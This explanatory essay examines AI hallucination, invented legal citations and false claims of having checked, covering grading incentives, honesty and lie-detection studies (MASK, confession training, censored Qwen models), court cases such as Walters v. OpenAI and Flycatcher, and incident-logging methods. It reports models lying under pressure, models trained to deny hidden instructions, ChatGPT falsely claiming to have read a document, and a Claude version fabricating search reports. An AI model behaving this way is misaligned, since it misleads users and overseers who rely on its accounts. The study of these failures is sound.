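The last two columns are scores per 100 questions, calculated from the percentages. o4-mini ranks first on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers, though it makes nearly three times as many errors. A penalty of just 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse the order.

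The comparison shows that the incentive exists but also suggests that a developer can resist it. OpenAI trained the newer model to decline half the questions while most leaderboards still gave no credit for declining. The two models differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from the figures how much of o4-mini's guessing came from the way people grade tests.

The other half of the paper's theory explains why a model makes things up even before post-training. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong after the first stage of training. The page on which a court decision starts is largely a fact of this kind, while the decision's year is easier to predict from the volume number. Post-training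 could remove many of these errors by teaching the model to decline, but on this theory right-or-wrong grading hinders that. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can decline to answer.

### From the first answer to its defence

The argument formally covers follow-up questions too, because the prompt can include the earlier conversation. Suppose the user asks "Is that case real?" and the model's probability that it is real is $p$. Under right-or-wrong grading, the expected score is $p$ for "yes", $1-p$ for "no" and zero for "I can't tell". This grading discourages an honest "I can't tell", but it favours "no" over "yes" when the model considers the case more likely fake than real. A model that follows this incentive will defend an invented case only if it judges that the case probably exists. That may happen often, since the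 invented text is still in the context and makes the case seem more likely to be real.

The incentive to guess explains the results of Zhang and colleagues less well. GPT-4 defended false claims that it mostly rejected when asked about them in a new session, so it could have made a better guess than the one it gave. Their paper offers snowballing as an alternative to the usual explanation that hallucinations come from gaps in knowledge.

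False reports of checking are the hardest to explain this way, because the argument applies to questions where the model is uncertain, and the context normally shows whether a search took place. A benchmark that grades only the final answer gives the same score whether or not the model adds "I double-checked". If training rewards that phrase, the reward must come from elsewhere, such as raters who like the phrase and can't verify whether the model checked.

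Even for the first answer, the proposed threshold helps only if the model can tell how confident it is. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts from OpenAI in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matches its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. They also asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. An instruction like this, which an application could easily add to every prompt, was evidently not enough for this model.

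The framework also treats a response with one falsehood the same as a response with many, so a motion with one fake case out of nine would count the same as the *Wadsworth* motion, which had eight. The researchers acknowledge that degrees of error would be more natural for long answers. They also point out that search does not remove the incentive to guess, since right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful. If they are right, a legal research program could inherit its model's habit of guessing and show it mainly when a database search finds nothing.

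### A separate report, graded for honesty

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes an experiment in which Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried a different change to the rewards. They trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" on request after its answer.

The researchers used reinforcement learning. Part of the time, they rewarded the model's answer in the usual way, for being correct, helpful, safe and so on. The rest of the time, they asked the model for a confession after it had answered. In the confession, the model had to list every instruction and goal its answer should have met, including implicit ones, report how well the answer met each, and mention anything unclear in the instructions. A reward model then scored the confession on whether it was complete and accurate.

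The model earns a reward for accurately admitting in its confession that it made up a citation, whereas a test graded only right or wrong gives no credit for admitting ignorance. The researchers hoped this reward would teach the model to admit mistakes without making its answers worse.

The article gives these average results for five tests of hallucination:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
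| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations (39.2 out of 42.1), and about 78% of its confessions were true (39.2 out of 50.2). The four shares add up to only 95.3%, and the article doesn't explain the missing 4.7%. Depending on where it belongs, the 93% could be as low as 84% and the 78% as low as 71%.

A model that admits 93% of its inventions is a big improvement on the ChatGPT that said *Varghese* was real. But it also confessed after about a fifth of the answers that contained no hallucination, and these false confessions matter more when hallucinations are rare. Over 40% of the answers in these tests contained a hallucination. If only 5% did and both rates stayed the same, about 19% of the confessions would be true. A lawyer would probably soon stop reading confessions that were mostly false alarms.

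The model still hallucinated in over 40% of its answers, so a confession serves as a warning after the false text has been written. The application also has to request the confession and show it to the user. That request differs from a user asking "Is that case real?" in the middle of a conversation, so the model might admit an invention in its confession and still defend it to the user. The article describes no test of this.

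The model confessed at least half the time in 11 of the 12 tests, some of which covered other kinds of misbehaviour. According to the article, the researchers point out that a model won't confess to something it doesn't know is wrong. So the method depends on whether the model can recognise that its statement is false.

### Telling a lie from a mistake

A model that repeats a wrong date it learned has made a mistake. If a model gives the right date when asked neutrally but a wrong one when that is convenient, the error can't come from missing knowledge. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for this difference. It counts a model as lying when the model makes a statement that contradicts its own belief and intends someone to accept the statement as true.

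Calling anything in a language model a "belief" is contentious, so MASK uses a practical definition. The researchers ask the model the same factual question three times without pressure, and for yes-or-no facts they add two related questions. Answers that agree count as the model's belief, whether or not they are correct. They then put the model in a situation that makes a false answer attractive, such as writing for a client whom the truth would embarrass. Another language model extracts the claims from both sets of answers, and a program compares them. The researchers infer an intent to mislead from how they wrote the scenarios and do not test for it separately.

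Ren's team tested 30 models on about 1,500 such scenarios. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are now history:

| Model | Lied | Accurate when asked neutrally |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 82.2% |

In a comparison of 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to lie more. This may be partly because a model that knows more has more beliefs to contradict. The correlation weakened when the researchers left out questions on which a model had no consistent belief. Even so, training a bigger model on more text can't be expected to make it more honest by itself.

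One of the six kinds of scenario, "Doubling Down", tests whether a model stands by a falsehood it has already told. This is similar to defending an invented case under questioning, except that the falsehood in the test contradicts a widely documented fact, while *Varghese* is an obscure invention. ChatGPT's "yes" about *Varghese* would probably not count as a lie under the MASK method. When Willison asked about the case, ChatGPT sometimes summarised it and sometimes said it could find nothing, and the benchmark would classify such inconsistent answers as showing no belief.

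The claim "Upon double-checking" is easier to classify. In one kind of MASK scenario, the relevant facts are in the context, so MASK omits the belief questions. The context usually also shows whether a search took place. If it shows no search, and the same model correctly answers that there was none when given the conversation and asked neutrally, then its claim to have checked contradicts a fact it can identify from the context. MASK has no category for false reports of checking, but adding one would be simple.

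Ren's team also compared changing a model's instructions with changing the model itself. A short system prompt asking for honesty raised the honesty score by 12.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and by 8.8% for the 13-billion-parameter version. Training that pushed the models' internal activity towards a more "honest" pattern raised the scores by 6.6% and 13.1%, respectively. The prompt therefore worked better for the smaller model and the training for the larger one, but neither stopped the lying completely.

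### Asking a model to judge its own statements

The researchers also asked GPT-4o a follow-up question designed to remove the pressure, for example by taking the model out of its role. Its answers about whether it had lied agreed with the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. This suggests that a model can often identify its own falsehood when asked in the right way. Two later studies looked at which ways of asking work.

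*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, used five settings in which a Claude model says false things. In two of them, the model was the public Claude 3.7 Sonnet under some kind of pressure. In the other three, the researchers had trained a model to lie, for instance to follow an encrypted instruction and then deny that there was one. They ruled out training data about the facts in question, because a developer who needs a lie detector usually lacks the correct answers.

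The honesty training used invented situations unrelated to the tests. In one, a car-repair assistant has hidden instructions to play down safety problems and tells a driver that a grinding brake is normal. The driver asks whether that was honest, and in the training example the assistant admits that it was not. Training on such examples raised the average honesty rate in the five test settings from 27% to 52%, and adding a special prompt raised it to 65%. Training on unrelated material such as computer code helped much less, so most of the gain seems to come from what the examples taught.

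To detect lies, the researchers asked each model whether its own statements were false. The average AUC was 0.82, where guessing gives 0.5, and honesty training raised it only to 0.88. Even models trained to lie could often identify their lies when shown them in a separate conversation, so the lying apparently depended on the situation. Asking in the next turn of the same conversation, as a suspicious user would, worked less well than quoting the whole conversation in a new prompt.

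Wang defines lying more broadly than Ren and colleagues do. The definition requires no intent to mislead, and it includes false statements by a model that generally knows better but is "temporarily confused". GPT-4's snowballed claims, such as the false factorisation of 9677, would mostly count as lies under this definition, though many people would call them mistakes. Wang uses this broad definition because it covers the false statements that someone could in principle detect using only the model that produced them.

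In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models that give false or evasive answers on topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. They chose these models because models deliberately trained to lie may behave unlike ordinary ones. The Chinese models sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so they have the information. GPT-5.2 generated 960 questions, and the researchers kept 90 that one Qwen3 model had answered especially inaccurately. They compiled more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might include, and collected ten answers per question from that model and a smaller one.

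In the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, general honesty training raised the share of facts that appeared across ten answers from 26% to 73%. None of the training examples covered the censored topics, so the model must already have contained these facts. No method removed all the false answers.

The way the researchers asked mattered even more here than in Wang's study. When they said an answer came from another model, both Qwen models judged it nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini, the uncensored model that supplied the facts. When they asked in the same conversation whether the last response contained anything inaccurate, the larger model raised more false alarms. The smaller one's confessions were misleading, because it confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

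Both studies therefore suggest that an application should check a doubtful citation by quoting the conversation in a new session instead of asking "are you sure?" in the same session. OpenAI's confession experiment suggests that training can make asking within the same conversation much more effective, though the models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

These findings do not apply directly to invented court cases. The Qwen models had learned what happened in 1989 and suppressed it. A model that invents a case has no true case to reveal, so the most it can honestly say is that it has no reliable memory of one. Training has to make it say so only for unfamiliar cases, which depends on how well it can tell them from familiar ones. The results on lying apply more directly to false claims to have checked something. Casademunt and colleagues mention that in Anthropic's own testing,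 an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated a report of search results that it knew the user could not verify.

### What a successful retraining would show

If a developer retrains a model without changing the application, and the model stops defending invented cases, then retraining was enough to fix the problem in that application. This doesn't show that the model was the only cause, because changing the application might also have worked. A law firm that rents its model from another company usually can't retrain it, so it would have to fix the application regardless of the result.

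Even if honesty training worked, it would not show which part of the original training caused the problem, either. In Casademunt's study, training on ordinary chat examples unrelated to honesty also made the models more truthful, perhaps by disrupting what the censorship training had taught. A developer would need a comparison model with the same amount of unrelated training to show that the honesty examples made the difference. Even a clear difference would not prove that right-or-wrong grading caused the problem, since honesty training might overcome a habit the model learned another way, such as by imitating people who say they have checked.

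A failure would be just as hard to interpret, because the training might have been poor or the model might have had no way of telling that the case was fake. If the model had no way of telling, the most it could honestly say would be "I can't tell", and the user would need an application that can look the case up.

The confession experiment doesn't isolate the model in this way, because it adds a request that an ordinary chat application doesn't send. OpenAI could isolate it by putting GPT-5 Thinking and the version trained to confess into the same application, without that request. Half of the conversations would contain a real citation and half an invented one, and the user would always ask "Is that case real?" The researchers would have to count the real cases that each model withdrew as well as the fake ones it defended. If the trained model withdrew a fifth of the real ones, as its rate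 of false confessions suggests it might, a lawyer who asked about ten real precedents could lose two of them.

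## Who answers in law: users, deployers and developers

When a chatbot's made-up statement leads to a lawsuit or a sanction, courts mostly ask who put the statement forward, who relied on it and how careful each party was. The rules differ for the user who passes the text on, the company that offers the chatbot to its customers (the deployer) and the company that built the model (the developer).

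### A lawyer has to read the case

In June 2025 the lawyer Steven Feldman asked a federal court in New York to dismiss a trademark suit that the toy company Flycatcher had brought against his client, Affable Avenue. Fourteen of the 60 cases in his brief did not exist. According to Judge Katherine Polk Failla, in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Feldman testified that he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He ran some of the arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features, used a citation checker called Paxton AI, and then had AI check the brief again, but he never checked the citations himself.

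Feldman suspected that the automated checks had introduced the errors. Failla did not believe him and found that he had used AI to generate the fake citations. But she said he would have broken the rules even if his account were true, because he had cited cases without reading them. Federal Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry before filing, and an appeals court had already held that this means at least reading the authorities cited.

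Under that rule, a chatbot's assurance does not count as a check, even when it is correct. If ChatGPT had found *Varghese* on Westlaw, Schwartz would still have had to read the decision, and to get the text from another source, because ChatGPT had also made up the text of opinions it gave him.

Feldman filed two more documents with false citations. One cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, but the reference leads to a page in an unrelated criminal appeal. When another defendant's lawyer pointed this out, Feldman defended the invented case, as a language model can. He insisted that his citation existed and sent the judge a screenshot of a search result with a similar name and a different citation. In February 2026 Failla found that he had acted in bad faith and entered judgment against his client because of Feldman's conduct. Her opinion does not establish which program invented the cases, and the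 result did not depend on it.

Some courts have made the duty more explicit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a rule change in one state that requires filers to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring lawyers to certify how they had used AI but decided against it, according to the legal data vendor Vaquill.

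### What the count of cases includes

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. It listed 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that most involve fake citations, but he also includes other kinds of invented argument. He normally lists a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Some entries record only a warning, so the total is not a count of sanctions.

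People without a lawyer account for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. Vaquill counted 14 entries involving American lawyers from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to October. These numbers don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged. Judges and opposing lawyers have presumably also become better at spotting fakes.

The database has a field for the AI tool, but in 466 of the 587 lawyer entries, about four in five, it reads "Implied" or "Unidentified". Those entries don't name the product, let alone indicate whether its model or its search failed. The database is therefore a poor guide to the technical causes of the problem, though it is a good guide to how often courts encounter it.

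### An airline and its chatbot

Lawyers are expected to check sources in a way that an airline's customers are not. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The answer linked to a page stating that customers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline refused a partial refund.

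In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The airline did not explain why. Rivers (2024) said it was in effect arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on that site.

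Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which required a careless false statement, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to double-check one part of a company's website against another. He awarded $812.02, including interest and fees.

The decision does not describe how the chatbot worked, because Air Canada provided no information about it. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have been an older kind that returned prewritten answers. *Moffatt* is therefore not evidence about hallucination, but it shows that a deployer's liability to a customer depends little on what produced the error. It is also only a small-claims decision, and Air Canada relied on contract terms without producing the contract. A better prepared deployer might have got further with that defence.

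### What ChatGPT invented about Mark Walters

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the person suing had not used the chatbot. The journalist Frederick Riehl turned to it on May 3, 2023, for a summary of a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group, had just filed against Washington State's attorney general. OpenAI (2024) describes the exchange in its brief to the Georgia court. The brief is one side's argument, but it cites the chat logs line by line, so the conversation is better documented than Schwartz's.

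Riehl first pasted parts of the legal complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new conversation, entered only the complaint's web address, and asked ChatGPT to read the complaint and list the accusations. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents. When Riehl entered the address again, ChatGPT apologised, claimed to have reviewed the document, and described a suit about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. He asked again whether it could read the document, and it answered "yes" and named the defendant as Mark Walters, a radio host. Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, and the real complaint had nothing to do with him.

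Riehl confirmed with Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation, that the story was false, then asked ChatGPT why its reply had nothing to do with the document. ChatGPT answered that the document "appears to be a genuine legal complaint" by Gottlieb against Walters. The version Riehl used, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no connection to the internet, so ChatGPT had falsely claimed to have read the document and then defended that claim.

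The two conversations also come close to an experiment, because ChatGPT summarised the complaint correctly when its text was in the context and invented one when it had only the link. An application that opened the link, or refused to continue when it couldn't, would probably have prevented the invention. But the model had given an honest answer one message earlier, so the missing tool did not force it to make something up. Riehl and Walters typed the same inputs the next day and could not reproduce the error, which is unsurprising because the system chooses its words partly at random.

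Riehl testified that at one point he suspected ChatGPT had found a different lawsuit in files closed to the public. Schwartz had made a similar assumption about *Varghese*. Unlike Schwartz, Riehl had the real document and published nothing.

### Why OpenAI won

OpenAI had warned Riehl several times. Its terms of use stated that output might not "accurately reflect real people, places, or facts" and that users should evaluate its accuracy. A similar warning stayed on the screen below the text box. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up.

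Judge Cason ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her reasoning at length. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact without trying to verify it, and that Riehl had not believed it. She also held that Walters had not shown fault. As a public figure, he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He could not prove even negligence, because he offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He had also conceded that he suffered no harm.

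Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make errors. Cason replied that this would make a developer liable for every mistake, however much care it took. Walters's lawyers had also argued, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, that OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a research tool and that people expect research tools to give them facts. Many people do seem to use it that way, but the argument was weak when applied to Riehl, who had the complaint in front of him.

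According to AEI, a Washington think tank, Cason counted ChatGPT's statement that it could not open the link among the warnings Riehl received. That accurate first answer therefore helped protect OpenAI from liability for the false ones that followed.

The ruling may not help a developer much when a user believes the output and acts on it. Goldman thinks little can be learned from the case because it was so weak, but he notes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat defamation claims, this kind of lawsuit has no future. He also points out that OpenAI, as the largest company in the field, more or less sets the industry standard by which courts would judge it.

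### Later suits against developers

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits, Though Alleging Mischaracterization* (2026) counted nine American suits over allegedly defamatory AI output by June 2026. The table lists some of them and a German case. The outcomes of the Meta and Wolf River cases come from *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a survey by the Taiwanese outlet 報新聞 that followed the disputes up to November 15, 2026.

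| Dispute | What the AI output allegedly claimed | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Starbuck v. Meta, Delaware | The activist Robby Starbuck took part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol | Settled in August 2025 for an undisclosed amount |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google, Minnesota | The state attorney general was suing this solar company | Back in state court since January 2026, with no reported ruling on the claim itself |
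| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | Starbuck had committed sexual assault and other crimes | Judge refused to dismiss the suit in July 2026 |
| Grybniak v. Google and v. X | A court had held Sergii Grybniak responsible for fraud | Reported as new in June 2026 |
| Two publishers v. Google, Munich | The publishers had links to scams | Court ordered Google to stop in May 2026, and Google said it would appeal |

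Wolf River has evidence of harm, which Walters lacked. According to PPC Land, the company says in its complaint that customers cancelled contracts after finding the false claim through Google.

The Grybniak suits concern summaries that allegedly overstated what real documents contain. The alleged errors resemble the Stanford team's examples of legal products that found a real case and misreported it. Newspapers have long faced similar claims.

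In *Starbuck v. Google*, Robby Starbuck's evidence includes the AI's statements about itself. He alleges that Google's AI "revealed" that it had shown false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users. Google called this admission unreliable, noting that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system he accused of constantly making things up. Judge Meghan Adams let the allegation stand. Delaware courts ask at this stage only whether the alleged facts are conceivable, and they draw inferences in favour of the person suing, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) explains.

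That is reasonable as procedure, but the number deserves little trust. A model normally has no access to other people's conversations, so unless Google's application supplied usage data, the model probably invented the figure, much as ChatGPT invented a Westlaw search. Google's records should be able to settle this. Starbuck also alleges that at least two people approached him about false statements they had seen, so his case does not rest on the number alone. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) describes a "sensational" theory in the same suit for proving actual malice. That theory would be even harder to support if it relied on what the chatbot said Google knew.

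The Munich court took a stricter view of warnings than Cason did. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results, had connected two publishers with scams. Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor reports for Deutsche Welle that the court rejected this argument because the summary made sense by itself and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. According to PPC Land, the court also found that the summary combined material from several sources into a structure that none of them had. It therefore treated the text as Google's own answer instead of a list of other people's statements.

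The Munich ruling differs from *Walters* partly because the facts differ. Riehl had seen warnings and knew the truth, while somebody searching for a publisher would probably not have seen a warning or known the claims were false. The Munich ruling is also preliminary. The publishers wanted the false claims to stop, whereas Walters wanted money from OpenAI for a statement ChatGPT had made to one user.

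### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but does not have to prove negligence, which Walters failed to do. A disclaimer cannot exclude this liability.

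The directive makes the manufacturer of the finished product liable, along with the manufacturer of any defective component that caused the defect. A language model inside another company's program would probably count as a component. Its developer would then have a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions the product's manufacturer gave. The developer's liability could therefore depend on whether the model or the application was at fault.

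Courts can help a claimant by ordering companies to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if a company refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

However, individuals can claim compensation under the directive only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, and purely financial losses. It would not cover Moffatt's fare, Wolf River's contracts, a lawyer's fine or damage to a reputation, though claims under national law remain possible.

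Someone would have a stronger claim if they fell ill because a chatbot falsely said it had checked two medicines for interactions. But the developer could point to a recital in the directive stating that information is not a product. Courts will have to decide whether a false answer is a defect in the software or merely bad content.

### When the court needs to know which part failed

A lawyer has the same duty to read a cited case whether the model invented it or the search returned it. Knowing the product can still affect how much a lawyer checks, because the American Bar Association's guidance, which Vaquill quotes, says the amount of verification depends on the tool and the task. But in *Farris*, the case about errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, the appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal technology companies.

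A customer like Moffatt also doesn't need to work out whether the model or the application was at fault. The deployer may need to if it wants to recover what it paid the customer from the company that supplied the model, and whether it succeeds would depend largely on their contract.

Courts hearing the defamation suits have mostly not had to divide responsibility between developer and deployer, because OpenAI, Google and Meta each ran their own models in their own products. That would be harder to avoid if a small company's application, running on a rented model, accused somebody of a crime. A court might then have to ask what each company knew and could have prevented.

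Technical evidence could also matter when only one company is involved. Walters lost on negligence partly because he could not show what a careful publisher would have done. A future claimant might test the same model in an application that tells users when it has failed to open a link, and show that the model produces fewer false summaries or that fewer readers believe them. If other companies already used such a notice, the claimant would have much of the evidence that Walters lacked.

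## How to tell which layer produced the false answer

Testing whether a different application would have prevented a false answer requires knowing what the original application did. For most of the incidents described so far, the surviving records are not detailed enough to establish that.

| Incident | False output | Could the system search? | Surviving record | What one can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
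| *Mata v. Avianca* | Six decisions, and a claim to have double-checked one | Almost certainly not | Chat history and undated phone screenshots | The model wrote both, with a small doubt about web browsing |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | A lawsuit against Walters, and a claim to have read it | No | Chat logs | The model wrote both, and the application couldn't open the link |
| Transluce's o3 tests | Code runs and a laptop | It had no tool for running code | Transcripts | The false reports came from the model, but the effect of the missing tool is unclear |
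| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* | Eight cases | Unknown | The lawyer's account of his prompts | MX2.law supplied the fakes, but nobody knows which part of it failed |
| *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* | 14 cases in the first brief | Unknown for the program that invented them | Court filings and disputed testimony | Not even which program invented the cases |
| Stanford's tests of legal products | Mostly false claims about real documents | Yes | Questions and final answers | The product failed at an unknown step |
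| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | A refund rule | Unknown | The answer and its link | The airline's website was wrong, perhaps without any language model |
| Princeton's GPT-5 citation checker | A "verified" mark without direct evidence | Yes | Every search and every status | The model overstated what it had found |

Some of the firmest conclusions, such as Transluce's about o3, are about systems that lacked the necessary tool. Many chatbots now have search, so an investigator can rarely rule out a tool call that way and needs the log.

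People's later accounts are poor evidence of which layer produced the false answer. In *Mata*, the affidavit that came with the invented opinions described them as "only what is made available by online database", and Judge Castel noted that it named no database. A reader who believed the affidavit would have concluded that a search had returned *Varghese*.

In *Flycatcher*, Judge Failla wrote in her *Opinion and Order* that she was concerned about "the genesis of these misstatements". But when Feldman could explain himself in person, she wrote, he "chose to give many answers, only a few of which were true" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client*, 2026).

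The *Wadsworth* record at least allows a rough comparison. The U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming noted that all of Ayala's other filings in the case appear to cite real decisions, and Ayala said he had never used AI this way before. When he used the new tool, he cited eight fake cases, which fits the firm's admission that MX2.law invented them.

### Four records to compare

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list the information that investigators need when an AI agent causes harm. They borrow from fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes. Their framework has three groups of causes:

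- System factors are choices in development and design, such as the training data, the system prompt and the code around the model.
- Contextual factors are the task, tools and information in the particular case.
- Cognitive errors are observable failures such as overlooking an input, with no assumption that the agent has a human-like mind.

The first group contains parts of both the model and the application, so the framework alone doesn't say which was at fault. The records that Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping are more useful for that. For an invented case or a false report of checking, four matter most:

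1. The exact context for that reply, after the application had trimmed or summarised the conversation.
2. The raw model output, including tool calls and any chain of thought, before the application changed anything.
3. The tool log, in which the application itself records the time, input, result and errors of each call.
4. The text that the user saw.

Comparing them usually shows where the false text entered.

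| What the records show | Where the false text came from |
|---|---|
| The output claims a search, but the log shows none | The model made a false report |
| The model requested a search, but the application never ran it and returned no error | The application lost the request, and the model invented a result |
| The search returned nothing, the context includes this empty result, and the model still cites a case as found | The model failed |
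| The search returned nothing, but the application hid this from the model | The application withheld the warning, and the model filled the gap |
| The search returned a page that repeats an invented case | The model copied a bad source that the application had supplied |
| The link or citation appears only in the displayed text | The application added it |

The log has to cover the whole conversation. If the application ran a search three turns earlier, the model's claim "I looked it up" may be true even though the result is no longer in the context.

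The failure in the fourth row is easy to miss because the user sees nothing unusual. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that normally looks up a customer's order history but offers generic advice when a limit on the number of requests blocks the lookup. The tool log would show the error, and the context would show whether the model received it.

An application can also contain several models. Ezell and colleagues want logs for all of them, since one model may write a reply while another judges it. If a second model rewrites the answer before the user sees it, a citation missing from the first model's output could have come from the second. Investigators should then examine the second model separately as a possible source of the false answer.

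With these records, the two open questions about *Varghese* would probably take minutes to answer. Timestamps would show whether Schwartz questioned ChatGPT before or after the judge's May 4 order, and a tool log would show whether ChatGPT had browsed the web.

### Replaying the conversation

The four records show where the false text is, but not what would have prevented it. To find that out, an investigator can repeatedly send the same context to the same model with the same settings and count how often the false answer returns.

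One replay is not enough, because the application normally draws the model's words at random. If the false answer has probability $p$, the chance that it never appears in $n$ replays is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If an answer appears 5% of the time, there is about a 60% chance that ten replays won't produce it. It takes 59 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. So when Riehl and Walters typed the same inputs a day later and couldn't reproduce the embezzlement story, they learned very little about how likely it had been.

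A replay must also use the same version of the model. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the exact version, the temperature and the random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. On his weblog, Willison (2025) quoted OpenAI's Ted Sanders as saying that OpenAI never silently changes the models it offers to developers under a fixed name, except for "chatgpt-4o-latest". A developer can therefore repeat an old test on a fixed model for as long as OpenAI offers it. ChatGPT users can be less sure that the model hasn't changed. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it overly flattering, so replaying an April 20 conversation a week later could have tested a noticeably different model.

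Once the investigator knows how often the original context produces the false answer, they can change one element and run the same number of replays. They might replace the invented citation with a real one, restore reasoning that the application deleted, or rewrite the system prompt. A system prompt can greatly affect a model's answers. In May 2025 an altered prompt led xAI's chatbot Grok to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, according to a company statement that Ezell and colleagues cite. Running the same model with the old prompt would test that explanation.

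Some changes alter two things at once. Adding a search tool gives the model a description of the tool as well as search results, and either could affect its answer. Testing a dummy tool that always returns an error would help separate the two effects. When the investigator swaps the model, the replacement receives an earlier reply that another model wrote, and it may be less likely to defend that reply. The investigator can run the swap twice, once with the original reply and once with the new model writing its own from the start.

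### Two models in two settings

To learn how a product behaves in general, and not just in one conversation, a developer can test two models inside and outside the application. The numbers in the following example are invented. Each conversation contains an invented citation, and the tester asks, "Did you look that up?" A reply counts as a false report if it claims a search that isn't in the log.

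| False reports per 100 challenges | Alone | In the application |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 | 40 |
| Model B | 4 | 10 |

"Alone" means in the plainest possible application, with no special instructions or tools.

Using model A instead of model B adds 8 points when each runs alone (12 − 4) but 30 points in the application (40 − 10). The application adds 6 points with model B (10 − 4) and 28 points with model A (40 − 12). The developer could truthfully report that the model matters much more than the application (30 points versus 6) or much less (8 versus 28) by choosing which differences to compare.

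The gap between the best and worst combinations is 36 points. If you change the model first and then add the application, you attribute 8 points to the model and 28 to the application. If you add the application first, you attribute 6 points to it and 30 to the model. Averaging the two orders gives 19 points to the model and 17 to the application. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint result among the people who produced it.

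The average looks like a fair answer, but it hides where most of the gap comes from:

$$36 = 8 + 6 + 22$$

Model A adds 8 points without the application, and the application adds 6 without model A. The other 22 points appear only when the two are combined. Averaging splits those 22 points equally between them. This is a reasonable convention, but the test results don't support an equal split over any other.

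The shares also depend on which model the developer compares with model A. Suppose the developer had used a model C that makes 10 false reports alone and 38 in the application. The gap would then be 30 points, with 2 from the model and 28 from the application in either order. The application's share would rise from 47% to 93%, even though neither model A nor the application had changed.

To choose a repair, the developer needs to know how many of the current 40 false reports each change would remove. Switching to model B removes 30, while keeping model A and dropping the application's additions removes 28. These add up to 58, but making both changes removes only 36, because 22 of the false reports depend on the combination of model A and the additions, and either change alone eliminates them.

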